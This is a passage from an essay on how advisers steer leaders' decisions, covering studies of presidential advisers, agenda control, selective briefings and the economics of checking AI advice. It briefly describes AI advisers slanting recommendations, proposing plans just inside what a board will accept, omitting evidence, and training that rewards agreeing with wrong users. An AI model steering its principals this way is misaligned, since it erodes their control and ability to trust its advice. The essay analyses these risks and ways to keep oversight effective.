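Jost and colleagues then counted 950 presidential decisions about adversaries that came out of the meetings. Of these, 702 were conflictual, a category that runs from threats and faster weapons tests to the use of force. The researchers averaged the advisers' scores in each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. With other factors held constant, they estimated 0.14 conflictual decisions per meeting for the most dovish mix of speakers in the data and 0.42 for the most hawkish. Few staff changes would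 cause a shift that large, but on the same estimates, a rise of 0.1 in the advisers' average score goes with about a third more conflictual decisions.

The president's own score made almost no difference, moving the expected number only from 0.26 to 0.28. But the study covers only eight presidents, too few to separate the effect of their outlook from that of their other differences, so presidents may still matter.

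Jost and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers' hawkishness scores merely reflect the views of the president who picked them. The effect remains when they compare meetings within the same administration, where the president is the same. Differences between administrations account for only 4–18% of the variation in hawkishness, so most presidents had both hawks and doves around them. The 2023 draft also compares 70 candidates for 13 senior posts. Those who got the job were not significantly closer to the president in hawkishness than those considered and passed over, though a sample of 70 could miss a real preference.

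A president could still invite the hawks on days when he was inclined to use force. The researchers therefore control for the topics under discussion, and in another test they count only the officials who were entitled to attend every formal meeting. In a third test, they set the meetings aside and find that, over 501 months, the United States entered more military disputes in months when its senior advisers were more hawkish. These checks make it unlikely that presidents' choice of whom to invite explains the whole effect. They can't rule out that a situation worsening in ways the controls miss both leads hawks to speak more and makes aggressive decisions more likely.

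How much advisers matter in a crisis is less clear. In the published study, their effect is significant both in and out of crises. In the draft's count of conflictual decisions, the estimated coefficient for advisers' hawkishness is around three-quarters smaller during crises, but it doesn't shrink when the researchers subtract cooperative decisions from conflictual ones. Presidents may pay closer attention when war is near, which would give advisers less influence.

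Jost and colleagues also tested Saunders's idea. They found that hawkish advisers had about the same effect on presidents who had more foreign policy experience than their advisers as on other presidents. This counts against the simple view that a knowledgeable leader is harder to influence, but it doesn't refute Saunders, who was explaining how well presidents assess risk. An experienced president might follow hawkish recommendations as often as a novice does and still send back bad plans. Jost and colleagues also measured experience by years in military, diplomatic or intelligence posts, which is only loosely related to knowing what to ask about the occupation of Iraq.

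A leader's attention may matter as much as their knowledge in limiting advisers' influence. Malis and Thrall (2025), in *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, argue that officials' preferences shape foreign policy more when domestic politics takes up more of a leader's time, because the leader then has less time to monitor them. An expert president with no time to read would therefore be poorly protected from that influence.

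The meeting records do not show whether advisers changed the president's view or supplied one where he had none. The second possibility is more worrying for a leader who wants to keep her own judgment, because she would not feel she had given anything up. According to MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), the summary of a seminar by Kertzer, hawks appear to have distinctive advantages in these discussions. The study does not show that their influence made decisions worse, since a conflictual decision may be the right one. The work is continuing with a larger archive of nearly 700,000 pages.

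### What an adviser's office changes

According to a well-known saying about government, where you stand depends on where you sit, so diplomats recommend diplomacy and defence officials recommend force. Robert Schub, one of Jost's co-authors, tested this in a separate study of 61 occasions from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration when presidents considered using force. In nearly half, the civilian leaders of the State Department and the Pentagon took about equally aggressive positions. The Pentagon's leaders were more aggressive in 30% of cases and the State Department's in 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

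Advisers' offices did affect what they talked about. Schub trained a program to separate political content, such as the loyalty of an enemy's population, from military content, such as the location of its forces. State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers did. They also expressed more uncertainty, with about 5.6% of their words conveying it, against 5.0% for the others. The gap was wider between diplomats talking about politics and defence officials talking about military matters. Schub's main explanation is that satellites and spy planes can photograph missiles but not loyalty, so people who study politics have more to be uncertain about.

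In 1965, as the United States considered intervening in the Dominican Republic, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island. A State Department official warned that nobody yet knew which side the troops outside the capital would take. A president who heard only the defence officials would get more confident advice that covered less of the problem, though it would not necessarily be more warlike. George W. Bush made this mistake before the Iraq war when he sidelined the State Department, which was the department most likely to raise doubts about what would follow the fighting.

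### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI adviser's advantage in information resembles the one Saunders describes. No briefing in the four days before the board votes could give the chief executive the AI's understanding of several hundred companies. The gap also covers more subjects, because a general advises on war, while an AI system can advise on almost anything. A leader may have real experience in one or two fields, but on most of the questions she brings to the AI, she will be as inexperienced as the younger Bush was in foreign policy.

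She does have one advantage over him, because she can ask an AI twenty basic questions in private and learn enough to ask someone else a good one. This should make novices better at monitoring their human advisers. It helps less with monitoring the AI, since she would be learning what to ask from the adviser she wants to check.

Fluency also carries over to AI advisers, and it may remove a useful signal of how sure an adviser is. The presidents in Schub's study could hear that the diplomats were less sure than the generals. An AI system can write about troop numbers and political loyalties in the same assured tone, so readers may not be able to tell from the style which claims rest on firm evidence. Asking for a probability beside each important claim would restore some of that signal, if the probabilities are well calibrated.

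A leader who can consult an AI system at any time could give it a larger share of the conversation than any human adviser has had. In the meeting records, advisers' outlooks mattered when weighted by how much each adviser spoke, but the advisers rarely all leaned the same way. If the chief executive, her finance director and the board's secretary all consult the same model, they may come to the meeting with the same leaning and mistake it for independent agreement.

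That leaning is hard to guess. A president knows an admiral may want a larger navy and a minister may want the president's job, and can discount their advice. An AI system has no such ambitions, but its developer has commercial interests, and its training may leave it with tendencies that nobody intended. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found such tendencies by giving several models the same kinds of diplomatic scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than the others. Models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

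Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about which current system is hawkish, but the method is still valuable. Jost and colleagues had to infer Radford's outlook from his biography, whereas a government can test an AI system on a thousand invented crises before taking its advice. The government would have to repeat the test with each new version, and a model may respond differently to a real crisis described by the president's staff.

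A human adviser's public record is a source of power as well as information. Jost and Kertzer found in *Armies and Influence* that the public defers more to people with military backgrounds, even on questions unrelated to the military. A president who ignores a famous general may therefore lose public support. Powell's standing didn't stop the war, but it made his objections politically risky to dismiss. Ignoring an AI system's warning carries no such risk. If the chief executive asks whether the motor maker is overpriced and dislikes the answer, she can close the window, and the directors may never learn that she asked.

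The threat of dismissal also affects human advisers and AI systems differently. Schub argues that advisers who want to keep their posts have a reason to be honest with a president who can remove them, as Kennedy removed CIA officials after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. An AI system is easier to replace in one sense, because it won't resign in protest or write a memoir. But there is little reason to expect the risk of replacement to make it prepare a paper more carefully. That pressure falls on the company that sells it, which sees complaints and cancelled contracts but usually not the advice itself. A bad valuation will lead to a better system only if someone at the company that bought the motor maker discovers the error and reports it.

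## Control over information, options and drafts

By the time a board votes on a proposal, someone has usually made most of the choices already. For the motor maker, the AI adviser chose which facts to put in the paper, which companies to leave out and what the resolution would say. Whoever makes these choices can steer the decision, even though the board can still reject the proposal.

### Conclusions without their evidence

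One way to steer a leader is to pass on conclusions without the evidence behind them. March and Simon (1993) call this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, a classic of management theory first published in 1958. Someone draws an inference from the evidence and passes only the inference up the hierarchy. People further up can't compare it with the evidence, so they have to trust whoever drew it.

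Suppose the motor maker's largest customer will decide in the spring whether to renew its contract. The company is worth €220 million with the contract and €140 million without it. The AI reads two years of emails between the two firms, some friendly and some irritated, and puts the chance of renewal at 75%, which gives an average value of €200 million. The board's paper reports that figure and says revenue is stable. The average is correct, but the directors don't know that the value depends on one contract, or that they will lose money at the asking price of €150 million if the customer leaves. One of them may know the customer's head of purchasing and could have found out more with a phone call.

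Some absorption is unavoidable. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) restates March and Simon's explanation that people have limited attention and memory, so organisations split a large problem into parts and send each part to someone who can handle it. A director who insisted on reading everything the AI had read about an acquisition would not finish in time to bid.

Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, drew on March and Simon's work to conclude that anyone who controls the premises of managers' decisions hardly needs to give them orders, because managers have so little attention to spare. An organisation's vocabulary can shape those premises by highlighting some kinds of information and screening out others. Perrow was describing how bosses steer subordinates, but subordinates can steer bosses in the same way. If the template for a board paper has headings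 for legal, financial and technical risk, there may be nowhere to mention an irritated customer.

A leader can't tell from a briefing alone whether it has left out someone's concerns, and the consequences can be severe. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and several NASA engineers wanted spy satellites to photograph the damage. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reports that the leader of the mission management team never learned of three requests for such images. The shuttle broke apart on its return and all seven astronauts died. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the accident board saw parallels with the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, including "information overlooked or dropped from briefings".

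Experts often leave out their doubts for respectable reasons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* explains that some feel stating their uncertainty explicitly would suggest more precision than they have. But if experts don't say how strong the evidence is, decision-makers have to guess.

AI summaries can lose information too. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), AI summaries changed the sentiment of the original text in about 22% of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in about 6%. *REFER* (2025) cites several studies in which AI summaries failed to represent the full range of opinions in their sources. Newer models may do better, but a reader who has only the summary can't tell whether it is faithful to the original.

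On the other hand, a director can ask an AI adviser what the statement "revenue is stable" is based on and see the emails within seconds, whereas a human analyst might have needed a week to find them again. This faster access only helps a director who suspects that the statement leaves something out.

### Control over the options

Whoever writes the proposal can steer even a principal who knows everything, so full information would not solve the whole problem. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked this out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* for places where residents vote on local spending, such as school budgets. Officials have a monopoly on proposals. They propose a sum, and residents can only accept or reject it. If residents reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, which the law usually sets.

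Suppose a chief executive wants to spend €50 million on research next year, while her adviser wants €90 million. If she rejects the adviser's plan, last year's budget of €20 million continues. She dislikes overspending as much as underspending, so she prefers whichever budget is closer to €50 million. Rejecting the plan would leave her €30 million below that target, so she will accept anything from €20 million to €80 million. The adviser knows this and proposes €80 million.

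Now suppose last year's budget was €45 million. Refusing would leave her only €5 million from her ideal, so she accepts only budgets between €45 million and €55 million, and the adviser proposes €55 million. Her preferences and veto are the same as before, and the adviser still wants €90 million, so the better fallback alone has lowered the budget by €25 million.

If a leader's ideal figure is P and the fallback is a lower figure F, the most she will accept is 2P − F. The adviser proposes that figure or its own ideal, whichever is lower.

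| Fallback (€ million) | Budgets she accepts | Resulting budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 95 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 |
| 45 | 45 to 55 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 60 |

If the leader's fallback is 5, the adviser gets its preferred outcome. If it is 60, the adviser can't improve on the fallback at all. For fallbacks in between, the leader ends up exactly as far from her ideal as if she had refused, so the adviser keeps the whole benefit of the agreement. A veto alone guarantees only that she will do no worse than her fallback.

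Most voters can therefore be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call paradoxical. When every tax needs approval, a no vote means no money for the service, and voters will accept a very large budget to avoid that. In the research example, a chief executive whose refusal would leave nothing for research would end up with a budget of €90 million. If she let the adviser spend €45 million without asking, she would end up with €55 million. By the same logic, a company that makes every department justify its budget from zero each year gives more power to whoever writes the plan.

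A fallback can also be arbitrary. In Oregon, the amount a school district could raise without a vote depended on its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model there because neighbouring districts could have very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to their schools' needs.

Unlike Oregon's voters, leaders can ask for a different proposal. The chief executive can tell an AI adviser to rewrite the plan at €50 million and have the new version in a minute. The adviser then no longer controls which proposals she sees, as long as she knows she wants a €50 million plan. She had no such independent preference for the acquisition, because her idea of a good target came from the adviser's search. The directors, with four days to consider one candidate, are closer to the voters' position.

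A good fallback may not protect a group that votes on a series of proposals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who makes one proposal after another, each starting from the result of the previous votes. The paper proves that, under a condition that holds in many settings, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even if the voters are sophisticated.

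This example illustrates the idea with less sophisticated voters, who look only one vote ahead. Three divisions have €30 million each, and each division's head has one vote. The adviser favours a central project that has no money.

| Proposal (€ million) | Division A | Division B | Division C | Central project | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 20 | A and B |
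| 2 | 0 | 40 | 5 | 45 | B and C |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 75 | A and C |

Every proposal wins a majority, yet all three divisions end up far worse off than when they started. The same sequence would not work on a single principal with settled preferences, because she would refuse the first proposal that left her worse off.

### Where an AI adviser's slant comes from

The officials in Romer and Rosenthal's model want the largest budget they can get. They need not be selfish, since a school superintendent may believe that more spending is good for the town. An AI adviser without ambitions poses much the same problem if its recommendations lean towards 90. That tendency can come from the AI's training, from other choices its vendor made or from the question it was asked.

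The question put to the AI is the easiest of these to overlook. The chief executive narrowed the agenda herself when she asked the AI to find a company to buy. That ruled out building motors in-house or licensing someone else's design, so neither appeared in the paper. An aide who asks for "a plan the board will approve" also narrows the agenda. If the AI has the minutes of earlier meetings, it can estimate how much the directors will accept and propose something just inside that limit, as Romer and Rosenthal's officials would.

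In the Korean dispute over Gemini, each side asked its own question and got the answer it wanted. On other questions, rewording may change the answer very little. For *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production and find the cause. Park put each dilemma to each of several AI models 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy and competition.

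When the question was worded neutrally, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the option that put safety, honesty or a similar value first every time. Pressure reversed gpt-5-mini's majority answer in 15 of 60 tests and Claude's in 1 of 60. To find out why answers resisted pressure, Park compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In tests where the model had favoured the option that put such a value first, pressure reversed the raw version's answer in 20 of 30 and the trained version's in 5 of 57. The training therefore probably caused most of the resistance.

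Training also changed whose interests the model put first. When the raw Llama ranked five groups with a stake in a company's decision, it put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers 8%. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers 42%. Neither ranking is neutral, and a company that uses the trained model adopts its ranking without discussing it.

Some of this rigidity is welcome. Most boards would want an adviser that still recommends halting the food factory when money is short, and pressure did not change either commercial model's answers on physical safety or honesty. Park's pressures were brief and lacked the figures and reasons a real company could supply, and both commercial models were small. The results are more troubling on questions where reasonable companies differ. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, pressure reversed gpt-5-mini's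 answer in seven of nine tests and Claude's in one. Two companies could give the same instructions and get different advice because they chose different vendors.

### The emperor's secretaries

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that a ruler can lose real authority without anyone openly challenging it, as that authority moves to whoever selects the documents, writes the drafts and defines what counts as good performance. Its main examples come from imperial China.

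In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister so that he would hold all executive power himself. This left the throne with more paperwork than one person could handle. A Grand Secretariat grew up to deal with it, and its secretaries read incoming reports and attached a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve the reply or write a different one. Approving it took a stroke of his vermilion brush, but rejecting it meant working through the matter from the beginning. The throne came to depend on the secretaries' drafts, and according to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever they proposed.

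The Tang emperors lost control over the flow of documents. After the An Lushan rebellion of the 750s, they needed a faster way to send military orders, so they bypassed the civil service and used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could sometimes influence a decision without falsifying anything. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, it was too late to affect his decision.

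Niu also retells a story about the Qin court, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some stayed silent, and others said it was a deer. Zhao later prosecuted those who had called it a deer, and after that the officials were terrified of him. Niu compares Zhao to the scoring system in AI training, which can reward a model for agreeing with people who are wrong.

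The closest modern parallel to the Tang messengers is retrieval, the step that selects what an AI model reads. A typical retrieval system turns the question and every document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It ranks the documents by how close their numbers are to the question's and passes only the top few to the model. Suppose the motor maker's owner has supplied 4,000 documents, and the system picks the 40 closest to a question about future revenue. A letter in which the largest customer mentions "qualifying a second supplier" might rank 41st because it contains nothing about revenue. The AI then writes an accurate summary of the 40 documents it received, with no sign that the letter exists. Newer systems can run many searches and read far more, so they are more likely to find the letter, but they can still miss it because they have to stop searching at some point.

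Niu chose these dynasties because each isolates one mechanism, so they can't show how often rulers lose control in this way. Niu also statistically tests a related idea, that governments with more digital administration settle AI failures internally, so fewer become public. The test uses 80 observations from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu counts failures using the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported incidents, and measures digital administration with a United Nations index of online public services. A rise of 0.1 on this 0-to-1 index was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that the database recorded any incident in the country the following year.

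That estimate is significant only at the 10% level. An alternative version reaches the 5% level, but it uses just 48 observations from six countries. The index also had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per head. Niu acknowledges that a record of public incidents can't distinguish a government that prevents failures from one that conceals them. The index also doesn't measure whether ministers take advice from AI, so the test provides very little evidence about the Chancellor Trap itself. The argument from history is more persuasive.

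The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a more direct modern example. The tax authority used an algorithm to identify possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but families with a high risk score entered strict enforcement and debt collection, where Niu says the presumption of guilt was impossible to overcome. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice. The algorithm was only part of the cause. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, emphasised rigid enforcement, weak safeguards and a lack of effective remedies.

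### Making the preparation easier to challenge

Niu's most specific remedy is a log of excluded evidence. For each important recommendation, the system would list the documents the AI used, those it found but ranked too low, and the passages it cut for length, with a standard reason for each exclusion. Reviewers could then see whether, for example, customer complaints are repeatedly excluded. Producing the log doesn't require access to the model's internals, so a company could demand one from its vendor.

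Nobody will read all 3,960 excluded documents, so the log's value depends on how people search it. A random sample is good for finding patterns. If one excluded document in 20 contradicts the board's paper, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one. But the chance that it includes the customer's letter is only about one in 200. The finance director would do better to search the excluded documents for the largest customer's name, though no search of the log will find a worry that the customer never put in writing. Niu has not tested the idea, and reviewers may stop looking if they rarely find anything.

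Access to raw sources can fill some of these gaps, even if a leader doesn't read everything. She can ask which two or three claims the recommendation depends on and examine the evidence for those herself. In the motor maker's case, she would read the contract and the emails. She should also pick a claim or two without the AI's help, since a slanted adviser may misjudge which ones matter. Niu cites 2024 tests in which specialised legal research tools produced false or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time, although some providers claimed to have eliminated the problem. Those tools are now old, but a lawyer who wanted to check the providers' claims had to open the original cases.

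Asking for several options is a common remedy, but an adviser can comply without giving up any control. In the research example with a fallback of 20, an adviser asked for three budgets could offer 10, 80 and 95, and 80 would still be the best of them. The chief executive does better if she sets some of the terms in advance. She could ask for one plan at €50 million, one that continues last year's budget and one that the adviser prefers, each detailed enough to adopt the same day. Human staff might have had time to work out only one of these, but an AI can prepare all three overnight. A slanted adviser could still make the €50 million plan look worse than it is by dwelling on its risks or putting less work into it. This is one reason to get options from a rival AI as well.

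A leader can keep a fallback ready without the adviser's cooperation, and as in the research example, it can help even if the leader never uses it. For the acquisition, a fallback could be a second company that her staff have already examined, or an agreement with the owner that gives the board another month. Either would let the directors turn down the motor maker without being left with nothing.

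An unused fallback looks like waste. Examining a second company properly could cost several hundred thousand euros, and if the board buys the motor maker, a finance director looking for savings will ask what the money was for. The benefit is a better proposal or a lower price for the motor maker, but it won't be recorded in the accounts as a result of that spending.

Some fallbacks also become less useful as AI improves. A team that can value companies without AI is a good fallback while its work is nearly as good as the AI's. If the AI becomes much better, the leader loses more by rejecting its advice and relying on the team, even if the team is as skilled as ever. A second candidate, a longer deadline or a contract with another AI vendor should stay useful for longer, because each lets the leader reject a recommendation without giving up capable advice.

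## Why checking weakens as the adviser improves

A leader with the raw sources and a good fallback still needs somebody to check the adviser's work. Suppose the chief executive gives this job to her finance director, who spends two days on each valuation the AI produces. If he finds no serious errors for a year, he will probably cut that to one day, and later to an hour. Several economists have shown that checking less can be a sensible response to a good adviser. If that is why he checks less, reminding him to be careful won't help much, because careful checking will still take two days and turn up almost nothing.

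### An employee with a backstop

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to a principal who has both an employee and an AI system. The principal lets one of them make the final choice of project. The human who may receive this authority is therefore the leader's subordinate, not the leader. In the acquisition, the chief executive would be the principal and the finance director the employee.

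The AI identifies the principal's favourite project with probability E and otherwise recommends nothing. The employee learns about the projects with probability e, which represents his effort. The principal gets 1 from her favourite project and α from the employee's favourite. The employee gets 1 from his favourite project and β from the principal's favourite. As in the original model, everyone gets zero if no project goes ahead.

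When the employee decides, he picks his own favourite if his search succeeds and otherwise accepts whatever the AI recommends. If effort costs him e²/2, his expected payoff is:

e + (1 − e)Eβ − e²/2

When the leader has the final say, a little more effort adds benefit at the rate 1 − Eβ and burden at the rate e, so he stops at e = 1 − Eβ. If the AI decides, his search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he stops at e = 1 − E. In both cases he works less as the AI gets better (higher E). When he has the final say, he also works less if he likes the AI's choices (higher β), because he then loses little by relying on them.

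The table shows what happens when α is 0.9 and β is 0.8, which means the principal and the employee want nearly the same things.

| AI's reliability (E) | Effort if employee decides | Principal's payoff | Effort if AI decides | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
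| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without AI, the employee always finds a project and the principal gets 0.90. With an AI that works half the time, his effort falls to 0.6, so he finds nothing 40% of the time. The AI finds a project in half of those cases, and the principal's payoff falls to 0.74. Each time he stops looking, she loses a project worth 0.9 and gets one worth 1 with probability E, the chance that the AI works. If the employee decides, the AI therefore raises her payoff above 0.90 only when E exceeds 0.9.

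This result depends on the employee always finding a project when he works alone. If effort cost him twice as much, he would find one only half the time without AI, and the principal's payoff would be 0.45. An AI with a reliability of 0.5 would raise her payoff to 0.62, and every further improvement would raise it more. AI is most likely to do harm by reducing effort where the staff were already doing the job well.

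The table also shows that lost effort does little damage once the AI is good enough. With a perfect AI, the employee hardly works, and the principal is better off than with any less reliable AI. But the AI in this basic model fails by recommending nothing, so she loses only the project. A real AI adviser may recommend a bad acquisition instead. The model also assumes that the employee knows exactly how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies workers who misjudge an AI's reliability, and an employee who overrates the AI will stop checking too soon.

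Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI, or even an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations the employee dislikes so much that he works hard to avoid them. A chief executive would find either choice hard to defend to her board, because the company would be left with the worse advice whenever the employee's own search failed.

### The price of attention

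She could instead pay the finance director to keep checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that such payments have to rise as AI improves, which they call the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the expense may lead a rational company to delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system, or drop the checks and accept occasional failures.

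Suppose a reviewer values the time and effort of reading a document carefully at c dollars, and a share q of documents contain an error. If the company rewards the reviewer for each error caught, careful reading earns the reward only a fraction q of the time, so the reward must be about c ÷ q to make the effort worthwhile. If c is $5 and 5% of documents contain an error, the reward must be $100. If the AI improves until only 0.1% do, it must be $5,000. Both figures double if a careful reader notices only half the errors.

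The total cost depends on what the company can observe. If it can see each error the reviewer catches, it pays $5,000 once in a thousand documents, an average of $5 each. But a reviewer who reads ten documents a week would wait about two years for a bonus, and few people would stay alert that long. Often the company can see only whether the final document was right. It then has to reward every correct document, including the 999 in a thousand that the AI got right without help, and the cost approaches $5,000 per document. Fining the reviewer $5,000 for each missed error would create the same incentive more cheaply, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

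In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider any payment to reviewers that can't be negative and depends only on which final answers are correct. This includes random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with other reviewers. They prove that under every such scheme, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

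By the same arithmetic, a company should sometimes let checking lapse. If the adviser is wrong 0.1% of the time, a check that takes $5 of someone's time is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than $5,000. Most expense claims fall below that threshold. A €150 million purchase easily justifies weeks of checking, but the person doing the checking has much less to lose than the company does.

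*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference between what workers and their institution stand to lose. The workers in the model have no biases and know how good the AI is, yet access to it can still make some of them less valuable to the institution. The change can also be abrupt. When it is worthwhile for a worker to delegate one task, it is worthwhile to delegate every similar task, so a small improvement in the AI can take someone from doing all the work by hand to delegating all of it. Workers who are good at spotting the AI's errors are more likely to keep checking, and they gain the most from AI. The result is theoretical, but it means a chief executive may not see a gradual decline that would warn her.

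Making checks easier is often cheaper than raising the reward. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. If every figure in a board paper linked to its source, and that cut the cost of a careful check from $5 to $1, the required reward at an error rate of 0.1% would fall from $5,000 to $1,000. Predictable weaknesses in the AI also help, because reviewers can concentrate on documents where the error rate, q, is high.

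### Planting errors on purpose

Another solution, which Yin and colleagues propose, is to plant errors in some of the documents. The company replaces the AI's answers in a random share ρ of them with answers it knows are wrong, and pays a bonus to any reviewer who corrects one. Reviewers can't tell which documents these are, so they have to read them all. The bonus needs to be about c ÷ ρ, which doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. If 5% of the documents contain a planted error, a bonus of $100 is enough even if only 0.1% contain a real one.

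For every 1,000 documents, the company pays $5,000 in bonuses for 50 planted errors, assuming reviewers catch them all. If each planted error takes $40 of staff time to write and later remove, that adds $2,000. In return, careful reading catches the one real error that 1,000 documents contain on average. Spending $7,000 is well worth it if that error would have cost a million dollars, but not if it would have cost two thousand.

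A planted error also has to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to look for the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. These are realistic, but the supply shrinks as the AI improves, and a new model may make different kinds of mistakes.

Somebody also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a real decision. A false figure in a board paper could do more harm than an inattentive director, so the method is better suited to drafts that staff check than to papers that the board votes on. Boards also see too few papers for the method to work well. At a 5% rate, a board that considers ten large proposals a year would see one planted error every two years.

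A company can also use planted errors to estimate d, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, which it needs to apply the condition for useful overrides. If the AI is wrong once in a thousand times, the company could wait years for enough real errors to make that estimate. If its reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, d is around 80%, give or take 11 percentage points, at least for errors of that kind. The company can estimate f from the number of sound documents the reviewers wrongly reject.

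The proof assumes that reviewers calculate what effort is worth to them, but real reviewers may respond differently. Some experimental evidence suggests that the design of a reward matters. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with an AI's help. Dynamic incentives reduced their over-reliance on the AI and improved the joint human-AI results, but static incentives led people to game the scheme.

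### Recruiters with good and bad AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, describes an early test of these ideas. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He could score their decisions because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. He randomly assigned each recruiter no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. The recruiters knew which they had, and they could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

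Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and were more likely to follow its recommendation automatically. They were also less accurate. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

In the experiment, which is often cited as evidence that a worse AI can lead to better decisions, recruiters with the weaker AI were only one percentage point more accurate than those with the better one. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the company would have done best to let it decide. The recruiters who used it must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations to end up at 74.4%, so they were hardly following it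 blindly.

Collins also points out that the instructions said the firm was "very pleased" with the better system's choices and merely "pleased" with the other's, so the wording may have affected recruiters more than the accuracy figures did. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because both algorithms were simple predictors built for a single task. It supports the claim that people put in less effort when they have better AI, but not the claim that companies should buy worse AI.

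### Whose job it is to check

What people call an AI system may also affect how closely they check it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart.

In the experiment that followed, 813 of the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five budgets or job descriptions that contained errors. Everyone in the same field got the same documents. Some managers were told that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them, and others that a human employee called Alex had.

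Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But among managers whose organisations already had AI on the organisation chart, those who thought they were checking an AI employee's work scored 16% lower at finding errors than those who thought they had used an AI tool. The scores, which account for both missed errors and false alarms, were about 0.37 and 0.44. The "human employee" label didn't cause a comparable drop.

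The "AI employee" label also led managers in that group to assign about nine percentage points less responsibility to themselves and about eight points more to the AI. The share who asked for an additional review rose from 50% to about 72%, even though the experiment penalised unnecessary requests. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers the July 2026 version of the study, gives the same 16% figure and quotes Wiles's explanation that such managers are "just kind of kicking it down the road".

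These findings come from a small part of the sample. If 23% of the 813 managers had AI on the chart, that is about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. Organisations that put AI on the chart tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues found no such pattern for company size, industry or managers' own use of AI, but the result needs repeating. Still, a chief executive loses very little by calling her AI adviser a tool instead of the deputy finance director.

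Asking for another review may not solve the problem. When a review cost nothing, 98% of the managers in the "AI tool" group asked for one. If the finance director expects the chief executive to read the valuation closely, and the chief executive expects the board to, the valuation may pass three rounds of approval without anyone reading it carefully.

### Losing the ability to check

At first, the finance director could check the valuation properly if he had good reason to, but after several years of approving the AI's work, he may no longer be able to. Losing skill would also worsen the incentive problem, because someone out of practice needs more time to find the same error, which raises c.

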